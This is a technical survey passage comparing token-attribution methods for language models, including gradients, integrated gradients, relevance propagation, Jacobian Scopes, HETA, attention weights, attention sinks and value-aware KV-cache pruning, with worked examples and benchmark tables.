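The Taylor series that Liaw and colleagues use for a token that fades out also connects ordinary gradients to ablation. Here, turning a dial from 0 (present) to 1 (masked) moves the embedding of token *t* in a straight line from *x<sub>t</sub>* to a replacement *x′<sub>t</sub>*. With *d<sub>t</sub>* for the difference *x<sub>t</sub>* − *x′<sub>t</sub>* and *H<sub>tt</sub>* for the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the token's embedding, the leave-one-out effect is

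$$\Delta_t = d_t \cdot g_t \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_t^{\top} H_{tt}\, d_t \;-\; \cdots$$

Gradient times input is a first-order estimate of the effect of replacing a token's embedding with zeros. Using another word's embedding instead of zeros gives an estimate of the effect of substituting that word. Neither replacement is equivalent to deletion, because deletion also shifts the later tokens to earlier positions.

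Liaw and colleagues put the dial in the attention computation instead, so their first term estimates the effect of masking. They note that researchers haven't agreed on where to put the dial.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, derive the exact error of a first-order estimate for any set of masked tokens. It is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|\,d^{\top} H(\xi)\, d\,\bigr|$$

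where *d* combines the changes to all the masked embeddings and *H*(ξ) contains the second derivatives at some point between the masked and the full input. For small changes, halving *d* cuts the error to about a quarter. But removing a word isn't a small change, so the error can be as large as the effect itself.

*H* also contains the interactions between tokens. For the prompt that gives a door code twice, the target output is 1 − (1 − *x*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *x*<sub>2</sub>), where *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are 1 when the corresponding copy is present and 0 when it is absent. With both copies present, both derivatives are 0, which matches the leave-one-out effects. Adding them gives a predicted change of 0 for removing both copies, but the output falls from 1 to 0, and the interaction term accounts for the entire drop.

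### Saturation and integrated gradients

A first-order estimate can also fail for a single token. Consider a target output that rises with its input up to 1 and then stays flat:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

At *x* = 2 the output is 1, and at a baseline of 0 it is 0, so removing the input changes the output by 1. But the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Higher-order Taylor terms don't help, because all higher derivatives there are also 0.

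Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline *x′* to the actual input *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{tk} = (x_{tk} - x'_{tk}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{tk}}\, d\alpha$$

Adding up the values for all *k* gives one signed score for token *t*. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2, and the slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. The average slope is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct removal effect.

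The token scores always add up to the difference in output between the actual input and the baseline. But a single token's score can differ from its leave-one-out effect, because the path changes all tokens at once. In the door code example, the derivative for each copy falls from 1 to 0 along the path and averages ½, so each copy scores ½. This equals its Shapley value, although removing either copy alone changes nothing.

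A confident model behaves much like the flat part of the curve. If *z<sub>j</sub>* is the logit of vocabulary token *j* and *p<sub>j</sub>* its probability, the gradient of the log-probability of token *y* is

$$\nabla \log p_y = \sum_j p_j\,(\nabla z_y - \nabla z_j)$$

When *y* has a probability of 0.999, the alternatives have a combined weight of only 0.001, so the gradient is usually tiny for every input token. For a single prediction, this mostly affects the scale of the scores. When scores are summed over a response of many tokens, the few uncertain response tokens largely determine the total. Differentiating the logit instead avoids this shrinkage.

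### Why this word and not that one

Each term in that sum compares *y* with one alternative, such as "barking" with "crying". The gradient of a log-probability therefore combines these comparisons, each weighted by the probability of the alternative. A contrastive target, as in Yin and Neubig's experiments, isolates one comparison. Its gradient takes a single backward pass, starting from the difference between the two logits.

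The two logits' gradients have to be subtracted before the norm is taken. Suppose both gradients for an input token have norm 5. If they are identical, the token has no first-order effect on the choice between the two words, and the norm of the difference is 0. If they point in opposite directions, the norm of the difference is 10. Subtracting the two norms instead would give 0 in both cases.

Pramanik and colleagues criticize TDD, a method that traces such contrasts through the model's internal vectors, because its scores depend heavily on which alternative the user picks. Some dependence is inevitable, since changing the alternative changes what the scores measure. It is still a problem for shortening text, because a word that helps the model choose between "barking" and "crying" may be irrelevant to every other choice the model makes.

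### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients require a baseline that represents the absence of information. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate how the scores depend on this baseline with the function max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 2). At the input (0, 0) with a baseline of (−1, −1), the function is 0 along the whole path, so both scores are 0. These scores correctly describe the removal, because the output is the same at both ends of the path. The method misses only the effect of an increase, such as raising *x*<sub>1</sub> to 2.1, which would change the output. Pramanik and colleagues count this as a failure.

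The usual baseline, a prompt in which every embedding is zero, causes a more serious problem for language models. Liu and colleagues tested integrated gradients on a text from which Llama 3.2 predicted that a person was "liberal". The plain gradient norm gave a high score to the input token "Columbia". Integrated gradients instead gave very high scores to the first tokens of the text.

Liu and colleagues then examined the gradients at different points on the path. Near the baseline, where the input hardly resembled text, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest positions. They attribute this to attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention but pass on little information. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. Gradients from these artificial inputs dominated the average. Hase and colleagues raised the same objection to masking, but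 here most of the path consists of unusual inputs.

Some methods use several paths or starting points. Gradient Shapley, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* includes in its comparison, approximates Shapley values by combining gradients from multiple points between the baseline and the input. The scores then depend less on the slope at any one point, but the intermediate inputs still don't correspond to real text.

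### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation uses the backward pass differently. It starts with the value of the target output and distributes it backward, layer by layer, in proportion to what each input contributed. The total stays approximately constant, so the final scores add up to about the output itself. In a linear layer, input *i* contributes *W<sub>ji</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* to the result *z<sub>j</sub>* and receives the same share of its relevance *R<sub>j</sub>*:

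$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If one input contributes 3 and another contributes 1 to a result with a relevance of 8, they receive relevance scores of 6 and 2. For a linear network, the scores match the leave-one-out effects.

Attention isn't linear, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, developed rules for it. When an attention weight multiplies a value vector, half the relevance goes to the weight and half to the value. The softmax needs a separate rule because it produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. With *s<sub>i</sub>* for the softmax output and *R<sub>i</sub>* for its relevance, the input *x<sub>i</sub>* receives

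$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Bigl(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Bigr)$$

Some relevance disappears in this step, which accounts for the part of the output that doesn't come from any input. An operation with a single input, such as an activation function, passes all its relevance to that input.

A program can compute these scores as gradient times input with altered derivatives at certain operations, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does for forecasting models. This takes close to the same amount of computation as one ordinary backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues tested their rules on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and image models, and reported more faithful scores than those from existing methods, including gradients and repeated ablation.

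The rules can assign an input different relevance depending on how a network computes the same function. In the saturation example, 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) equals the smaller of *x* and 1, so the output at *x* = 2 is 1. If a network computes the smaller value in a single operation, the input receives all the relevance, 1. If it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) step by step, the maximum is 0, so the constant 1 accounts for the whole output and the input receives 0.

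*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for multiplication can give different scores when the same product is computed in a different order. Its example multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. Multiplying 2 and 3 first gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 and 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any of the numbers to zero lowers the output by 24. In two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders, AttnLRP's scores correlated at only 0.79. Integrated gradients scores agreed perfectly between the two, but their correlation with leave-one-out effects was −0.37, so consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate.

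They also compared the methods on BERT, a 2018 model that classifies text rather than generating it. CP-LRP, an earlier set of rules, treats attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the value vectors. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out effects, and how much of the model's output remained as they removed tokens, starting with the lowest-ranked.

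| | Correlation, single sentences | Correlation, full movie reviews | Output kept, single sentences | Output kept, full movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.20 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 1.98 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 3.72 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 3.73 |

On single sentences, ignoring the softmax more than doubled the correlation with leave-one-out, with most of the gain coming from the middle and later layers. On full reviews, both versions of relevance propagation preserved more of the output than leave-one-out did, despite correlating weakly with it. Leave-one-out measures each removal with all other tokens present, while the test on reviews removes tokens one after another, as a program that shortens text would. A method that approximates single removals poorly can therefore still be useful for pruning.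 However, these results come from BERT, which is much smaller and older than the models whose prompts people want to shorten.

Later papers address other gaps. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions for transformers ignored the encoding of word order, which broke the rule that total relevance stays constant. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance propagation to the graph of operations that software records for ordinary gradients, so users don't have to rewrite the rules for each new model.

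### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient and changed the target. Let *y* be the model's vector at the last position after the final layer, and *J<sub>t</sub>* the matrix of derivatives of *y* with respect to the embedding of token *t*. Computing the whole matrix would take one backward pass for each number in *y*. They instead choose a direction *v* and score each token by

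$$\text{Influence}_t = \|v^{\top} J_t\|$$

which takes one backward pass from the single number *v* · *y*, with *v* held fixed. The direction determines what the score explains:

| | Direction *v* | What the score explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The target token's row in the matrix *W* that turns *y* into logits | One logit |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a small shift of *y* changes the predicted probabilities most | The whole distribution |
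| Temperature Scope | *y* divided by its own length | The model's confidence |

Semantic Scope is another name for the gradient norm of a logit. Using the difference between two rows of *W* as *v* would give a contrastive score.

Fisher Scope has to solve a problem with measuring changes in a distribution. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. It is therefore at its minimum for the original input, where its gradient is always zero. The first term that carries information is the second-order one:

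$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} J_t^{\top} F J_t\, \delta, \qquad F = W^{\top}\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}\bigr) W$$

Here δ is a small shift of the embedding and *p* is the vector of predicted probabilities. *F* can be computed directly from the probabilities, so the method gets second-order information about the distribution from a first-order pass through the network. Fisher Scope uses only the most sensitive direction of *F*. This direction accounted for about 37 percent of the total sensitivity on average, but using up to 256 directions barely improved the results, and each one required its own backward pass.

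Temperature Scope uses the length of *y*, which multiplies all the logits, so a longer vector makes the distribution sharper. The method is useful when a model continues a series of numbers and the range of likely numbers matters more than the exact next one. When Llama 3.2 continued a chaotic series, Temperature Scope gave high scores to earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. Semantic Scope with the single number "84" as its target didn't show this pattern clearly, because "84" was only one of about 20 plausible continuations.

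Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models predicted the last word of 1,000 stories from LAMBADA, a dataset in which that word depends on distant context, and of 1,000 translations from German into English. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zero vectors and averaged the drop in the correct word's log-probability. A larger drop means that the score found more influential tokens. Three of the twelve combinations show the range of results:

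| | Llama 3.2 1B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Gemma 3 4B, translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.19 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

The best Scope beat the best older method by a statistically significant margin in ten of the twelve combinations, though many of the margins were small. On Llama 3.2 1B, the difference of 0.04 corresponds to about 4 percent in the word's probability, while every gradient method did far better than chance. Surprisingly, Fisher and Temperature Scope mostly matched or beat the methods that were given the correct word, even though the test measured that word's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are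 also the ones its likely predictions depend on most. That would help with shortening a prompt before the model has written its answer, when there is no target word yet.

Integrated gradients clearly outperformed the other methods for Gemma 3 4B on translations. Gemma alternates between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this affects the methods differently. But the result also depended on what replaced the removed tokens. With padding tokens instead of zero vectors, integrated gradients scored 0.42 on these translations and Temperature Scope scored 0.48. On Gemma 3 1B, the same change nearly eliminated the differences between methods, and all of them scored 0.80 or 0.81 on stories.

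Integrated gradients can also do well when a few words decide the answer. On HateXplain, a dataset of posts labeled for hate speech, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that masking the words with the highest integrated gradients scores greatly lowered the models' accuracy. But the scores concentrated on a narrow set of toxic keywords and missed other words that mattered in context. Finding the words whose loss breaks a classification is easier than finding all the words a shortened post should keep.

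### Adding second-order terms

HETA, which Pramanik and colleagues published in April 2026, combines three measurements for each token:

$$\text{Score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

*M<sub>i</sub>* tracks attention through the layers to the target position and accounts for the size of the value vectors. If no path leads from a token to the target, its score is zero. *S<sub>i</sub>* measures curvature, the second derivatives that an ordinary gradient misses. *I<sub>i</sub>* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the token. The weights β and γ both default to 0.5.

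The full matrix of second derivatives is far too large to compute, since it has a row and a column for every number in every embedding. HETA instead multiplies the matrix by random vectors of 1s and −1s, which takes only a little more computation than a gradient, and averages the sizes of the results. Taking sizes discards the sign, so *S<sub>i</sub>* measures how strongly the slope changes around a token, but it isn't the second term of the Taylor series and doesn't correct a first-order estimate of removal.

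Curvature doesn't solve the saturation problem either. On a completely flat stretch, like the one in the example, the second derivatives are zero, as are the first. Only *I<sub>i</sub>* captures the effect there, because it is computed by actually masking the token, although Pramanik and colleagues use flat regions to argue for curvature. In smooth networks the curvature is rarely exactly zero, so the second derivatives can add some information.

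The experiments also suggest that curvature contributes least. In one test, Pramanik and colleagues swapped value vectors between contexts and checked whether any of the top five tokens came from the passage containing the evidence. At least one did in 86 percent of examples with the full HETA method, 77 percent without curvature, 73 percent without masking and 70 percent without the attention paths, compared with 52 percent for integrated gradients. In another test, on the older open model GPT-J 6B, HETA's ranking correlated at 0.78 with the effects of direct interventions inside the network, compared with 0.41 for plain gradients.

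The size of HETA's overall improvement depends heavily on the test. On LongRA, which places distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J on a measure called Soft-NC, while integrated gradients scored 1.87 and the best competitor 2.05. Soft-NC removes information at random, with probabilities that depend on the importance scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that in tests of this kind, the average of a method's importance scores determines how much of the input survives, so a method can do better without ranking the tokens better. With conventional deletion of the top tokens on the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60, integrated gradients 0.52 and the strongest competitor 0.59.

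Pramanik and colleagues also combined passages that contained an answer with irrelevant stories, and subtracted the share of importance on the story from the share on the evidence. The difference between two shares can't exceed 1, but they report values between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA. Those figures must come from a different calculation, so they are weak evidence for the size of HETA's advantage.

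### Compute and memory

For a prompt of *n* tokens, the methods need the following passes through the network:

| | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 | None |
| Gradient norm, gradient times input, a Jacobian Scope | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation | 1 | 1, with altered rules |
| Integrated gradients with 20 points | 20 | 20 |
| HETA | *n* + 1 | Several second-order passes per token |

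HETA masks every token in turn, as leave-one-out does, and then does further work, so it can't replace ablation as a way to save computation. Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds and 53.2 gigabytes of memory for scoring 1,000 examples of 1,024 tokens with GPT-J on one A100 graphics card. Approximating the curvature and splitting the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens reduced this to 245 seconds and 31.7 gigabytes, while the deletion score fell from 0.61 to 0.58. They also report 455 seconds for examples half as long, so the times are only a rough guide.

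Ordinary gradients take less time than ablation but need more memory. The backward pass uses intermediate results from every layer, so the software must keep them until that pass finishes, whereas an ablation run can discard most of them as it goes. For long prompts, memory can become the limit before computing time does.

A program that shortens text can use gradients to find candidates for deletion and ablation to check them. The check matters most for tokens with gradient scores near zero, since the program would delete those first and saturation can hide their effect.

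## Reading attention weights

A language model computes attention weights in any ordinary run, but it computes a great many. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each, or 672 heads. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each head computes about 500,000 weights, one for every pair of a position and a token that position can attend to. Turning these roughly 336 million weights into one score per token requires a rule for combining them, and different rules can rank the tokens very differently.

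### Rules for combining the weights

The simplest rule is to average. With *a<sub>tj</sub>* for the weight that one head gives to input token *j* when the model generates response token *t*, the score is the mean over all *m* response tokens, all *L* layers and all *H* heads in each layer:

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{LHm} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{t=1}^{m} a_{tj}^{(l,h)}$$

Averaging across heads can hide a strong signal from one of them. If one of the 672 heads gives a fact a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0.001, the fact's average weight is 0.0023. A comma that receives 0.01 from every head has an average more than four times as high.

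*H2O* (2023) adds weights up instead. Its purpose is to save memory. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in what researchers call the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. H2O discards the entries of tokens that have received the least attention so far, although it always keeps the most recent ones. At step *t*, the score of token *j* is

$$S_j = \sum_{i=j}^{t} a_{ij}$$

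In H2O, each head ranks the tokens separately, so a token can be dropped from one head's cache and kept in another's. An earlier method, SpAtten, adds up the scores across heads and layers. On three multiple-choice datasets, the model OPT-30B lost at most 1 percentage point of accuracy with H2O and between 1.3 and 3 points with SpAtten. Part of that difference may come from H2O's keeping recent tokens. A program that shortens text can't make a separate choice for each head, because deleting a word removes it for all of them.

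The sum also favors early tokens, since more positions can attend to them. If every position in a 1,000-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, no token matters more than another, yet the first scores 7.49, the 500th 0.69 and the last 0.001.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, tested H2O's score on 16 long-text tasks with three models, keeping 5 or 10 percent of the cached tokens. H2O's score performed 25 points worse than SnapKV, which counts only the attention from a short stretch near the end of the prompt. Correcting for the number of positions that can read each token narrowed the gap to 8 points, but it could also shift the selection toward tokens that were merely recent. Zhang and colleagues attribute another part of the problem to the many prompt positions that deal with formatting, because their attention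 poorly predicts what the model will need when it writes the answer.

Neither averaging nor summing takes into account that information moves between positions. By layer 20, the vector at each position already mixes information from many tokens, so a high weight on a position doesn't necessarily mean that the word there matters. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout, which traces the mixing back to the input. Rollout averages the heads in each layer into one matrix *A*<sup>(*l*)</sup>, adds the identity matrix *I* to represent the vector that each position carries forward, and multiplies the layers together:

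$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(A^{(l)} + I\bigr)$$

In an example with three tokens and two layers, the second token gives 0.8 of its first-layer attention to the first token and 0.2 to itself, while the third attends only to itself. In the second layer, the third token attends only to the second. Going by the second layer's weights alone, the first token contributes nothing to the third token's final vector. Rollout gives the three tokens shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in that vector.

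The same paper proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token. Both methods correlated better with ablation effects and gradients than raw attention did, and attention flow was the more reliable. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticized this evaluation for comparing the methods only with raw attention and for lacking a measure of relevance independent of the model. It left attention flow out of its experiments because the method was too slow.

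*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains that rollout assumes token identities combine linearly in proportion to the attention weights. This ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Rollout also has no target output, so its scores are the same whether we want to explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "barking" over "walking".

Another approach is to use only some of the heads. *RCStat* (2025) scores every head on the full prompt and response, then uses the highest-scoring ones to find the prompt passage that best accounts for a part of the response. However, the heads chosen for one model or task may not suit another. *DepthKV* (Dehghanighobadi and Fischer, 2026) discarded cached tokens from one layer at a time. Output quality dropped sharply for certain layers, which differed between models and datasets.

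### Attention sinks

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that the first token receives 71 percent of all attention in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, heads and positions. Tokens like this are called attention sinks. The softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1, so the weight has to go to some token even when none is useful to the head. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token becomes the sink because every later position can attend to it, and its own vector never takes in information from the rest of the text because it can't attend to later tokens.

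A token's position seems to matter more than the word itself. According to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), the first position in Llama 2's training texts mostly held a random token, and the model learned to use several initial tokens as sinks. When the model processed a long stream of text, keeping the first four tokens in the cache restored its performance, but keeping one or two wasn't enough. In *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) found a second sink in Llama 2 a little later in the text, often at the first period or line break.

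Sinks distort all of these scores. Average attention can rank the first token and a period above every fact in the text. In rollout, the error grows with each layer because the first token attends only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every later position gave the first token 0.7 of its attention in each of 28 layers, rollout would assign that token more than 99.999 percent of the total. Leaving out the first token only partly fixes this, because models such as Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B have several sinks.

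Some newer models have much weaker sinks. *ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) measured the share of heads that give the first token a weight above 0.3. That share was 86 to 90 percent in Llama 3 models and near zero in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-20B. Each head in GPT-OSS has a learned number that is included in the softmax but doesn't belong to any token. It can absorb unused weight, so the weights on the tokens add up to less than 1.

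### Multiplying by the size of the value vector

The weight determines how much of a value vector enters the mixture, but a large share of a very short vector is still small. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore multiplied the weight by the vector's length. If *ṽ<sub>j</sub>* is the value vector of token *j* after the head's output matrix has mapped it to the size of the running vector, the score is

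$$a_{ij}\,\|\tilde v_j\|$$

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector lowers the scores of most sinks, because their value vectors are usually short. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.1 scores 0.07, while a token from a fact with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 scores 0.2.

Guo and colleagues applied the idea to the KV cache in a method called VATP, which multiplies each token's accumulated attention by the sum of the absolute values in its value vector. With half the cache, VATP beat H2O on 12 of 16 long-text tasks for each of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Many of the gains were small, but on one question-answering task Vicuna scored 36.9 with VATP and 33.0 with H2O, compared with 39.3 with the full cache.

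VATP keeps the first few tokens whatever their scores. An attention sink carries little information, but removing it makes the softmax redistribute its large weight over the other tokens. This changes the head's output, so the sink can still be necessary for the model to work.

Later results with this correction were weaker. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer removed 60 percent of the cache and compared H2O's score with and without the value vector's size. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered 72 percent of questions correctly with the full cache, 47 percent with the reduced cache and no correction, and 46 percent with the correction. On another question-answering dataset, the correction raised accuracy from 54 to 58 percent. Dividing the same amount of memory unevenly across the layers had a much larger effect on HotpotQA, raising accuracy to 67 percent.

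### Adding direction

Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weights account for this by measuring how far each token's weighted vector reaches in the direction of the output *o<sub>i</sub>*:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = a_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

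The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A negative contribution means that the token works against the output. This table gives an example with four tokens, whose weighted vectors add up to an output of (0.5, 0):

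| | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight times length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.6 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Fact | 0.2 | (4, 0) | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| First filler word | 0.1 | (0, 3) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second filler word | 0.1 | (0, −3) | 0.3 | 0 |

Contributions always add up to 1. For a layer with several heads, *o<sub>i</sub>* is their combined output and the sum runs over all heads and tokens. A head that adds little to the layer's output therefore gets little weight, whereas plain averaging treats all heads equally.

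A word's contribution isn't the same as the effect of removing it. The two filler words cancel each other, so both have a contribution of 0. Setting the first one's value vector to zero would still change the output from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, −0.3), because nothing would then cancel the second.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, using math word problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens. In every head, they averaged each token's absolute contribution over all later positions and ranked the tokens by the result. They then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the actual text. If the ranking is good, zeroing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and zeroing the bottom tokens should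 raise it only a little. They did not zero sinks, which they identified by their close similarity to the start-of-text marker.

On the math problems, contribution weights did better than raw attention and two versions of attention times vector length in all four models and at every removal rate. Raw attention did worst, and adding direction brought the largest improvement. The results on web pages were similar, except in one DeepSeek test that removed the top tokens. Llama also kept its accuracy at higher removal rates on tasks such as multiple-choice questions.

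The direction component of the score helps explain the improvement, because it separates tokens with similar weights and lengths. For tokens after the first, attention weight alone accounts for 45 percent of the variance in contributions, weight and length together for 58 percent, and weight and direction together for 83 percent.

However, the removal test zeroes the same vectors used to compute the score, and it can remove a token from one head while leaving it in another. The token's keys also remain, so it still takes up its share of attention. Deleting a word from a prompt removes it from every head, including its keys. The results are therefore stronger evidence for pruning a cache than for shortening text.

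### What sinks do

A common explanation of sinks is that they let a head do almost nothing. As *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) summarizes it, attention on a short value vector produces an output close to zero, which leaves the running vector nearly unchanged. This also prevents information from different tokens from mixing too much in deep models.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information as well as absorbing attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, the value vector of the first token, the sink, has an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the others have a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. Many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens would therefore push the output in a shared direction, which the sink's value vector counteracts. When they gradually shrank this vector toward zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily. At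 zero, the outputs of weakly active heads moved into the range of directions typical of ordinary tokens.

They also point out that the head's output is shortest when the sink receives most, but not all, of the attention. If α is the sink's weight, *s* the length of its value vector, κ the typical length of the other tokens' combined vector, and γ the typical dot product between the two, the output has a length of about

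$$\|o\| \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

With *s* = 0.5, κ = 1 and γ = −0.1, the length is 0.50 when the sink gets all the attention but only 0.41 when it gets 76 percent. This pattern alone doesn't prove suppression, because it also appears with γ = 0, where the sink is at right angles to the other vectors and doesn't oppose them. The length is then smallest when the sink gets 80 percent of the attention. The negative cosine and the effect of shrinking the vector are better evidence of suppression.

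Other studies describe the sink as a constant that the model adds to its outputs. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites measurements showing that a sink's contribution within a head is nearly the same at every position. When a model has a separate learned bias that can absorb attention, the sink moves away from the first token. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's small value vector as a shared bias term, and reports that models for audio and video performed better when their head outputs were rotated toward it. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some sinks have large value vectors and can dominate a head's output.

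These accounts are compatible, since a constant can cancel a shared drift. They also explain why shrinking the sink's value vector harms the model even if the sink carries no specific information about the text. It makes sense to leave sinks out when ranking words by the information they provide, but to keep them in the input.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone found support for this when they allowed sinks to be removed. Removing the tokens with the highest attention broke the models immediately, because sinks ranked at the top. Contribution weights ranked the sinks lower, and performance declined more gradually. But ranking sinks low is dangerous when the lowest-ranked tokens are removed. Qwen3 8B deteriorated early in that test because most of the measures ranked its several sinks as unimportant.

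### When value vectors help in pruning a cache

Zhang and colleagues tested whether value-aware scores improve a selection that already works fairly well. They kept all of SnapKV's settings and replaced only its ranking score. For a block of cached tokens with total attention *a* and weighted average value μ, the new score is based on

$$\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^2 \|\mu - o\|^2$$

This is the squared length of the change in the head's output *o* when the block is deleted. Unlike a contribution weight, it measures the effect, within one head, of removing the block.

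Over 96 combinations of task, model and cache size, the new score raised performance by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. It helped in 73 percent of the cases where SnapKV had done worse than the full cache, with an average gain of 0.54 points. It helped in 32 percent of the other cases, with an average loss of 0.44 points. This contrast is partly due to chance, because an unluckily low SnapKV result puts a case in the first group and also makes the new score look better. When Zhang and colleagues used separate examples to sort the cases and to measure the change, the average gain fell to 0.32 points and the average loss to 0.20. The gain remained statistically significant, but the loss didn't.

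Park and colleagues went further and dropped attention from the score altogether. ValueDiff keeps the tokens whose value vectors are farthest from the average value vector in the cache. The table shows how much of their original accuracy three models retained on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, with room for 2,048 tokens from texts of about 8,000:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
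| Attention (SnapKV) | 75.5% | 77.2% | 80.2% |
| Length of the value vector | 53.1% | 86.9% | 50.2% |
| Direction relative to the average | 88.7% | 95.4% | 90.1% |
| Distance from the average (ValueDiff) | 88.1% | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| Distance from the average, with attention | 78.8% | 66.4% | 75.7% |

Direction again mattered more than length. Including attention made the results worse, probably because the cache had to discard tokens after every block of 128, before the model had read the rest of the prompt, and tokens that earlier positions ignored may matter later. Shortening a prompt before the model has answered raises the same problem, but explaining a finished response doesn't, because the model has already computed the attention weights that produced it.

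### Learning which heads to use

AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the raw attention weights but learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a source *s*, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(s)$$

*A<sub>lh</sub>*(*s*) is the attention that head *h* in layer *l* gives to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the response. θ<sub>*lh*</sub> is that head's learned coefficient, which is the same for every text.

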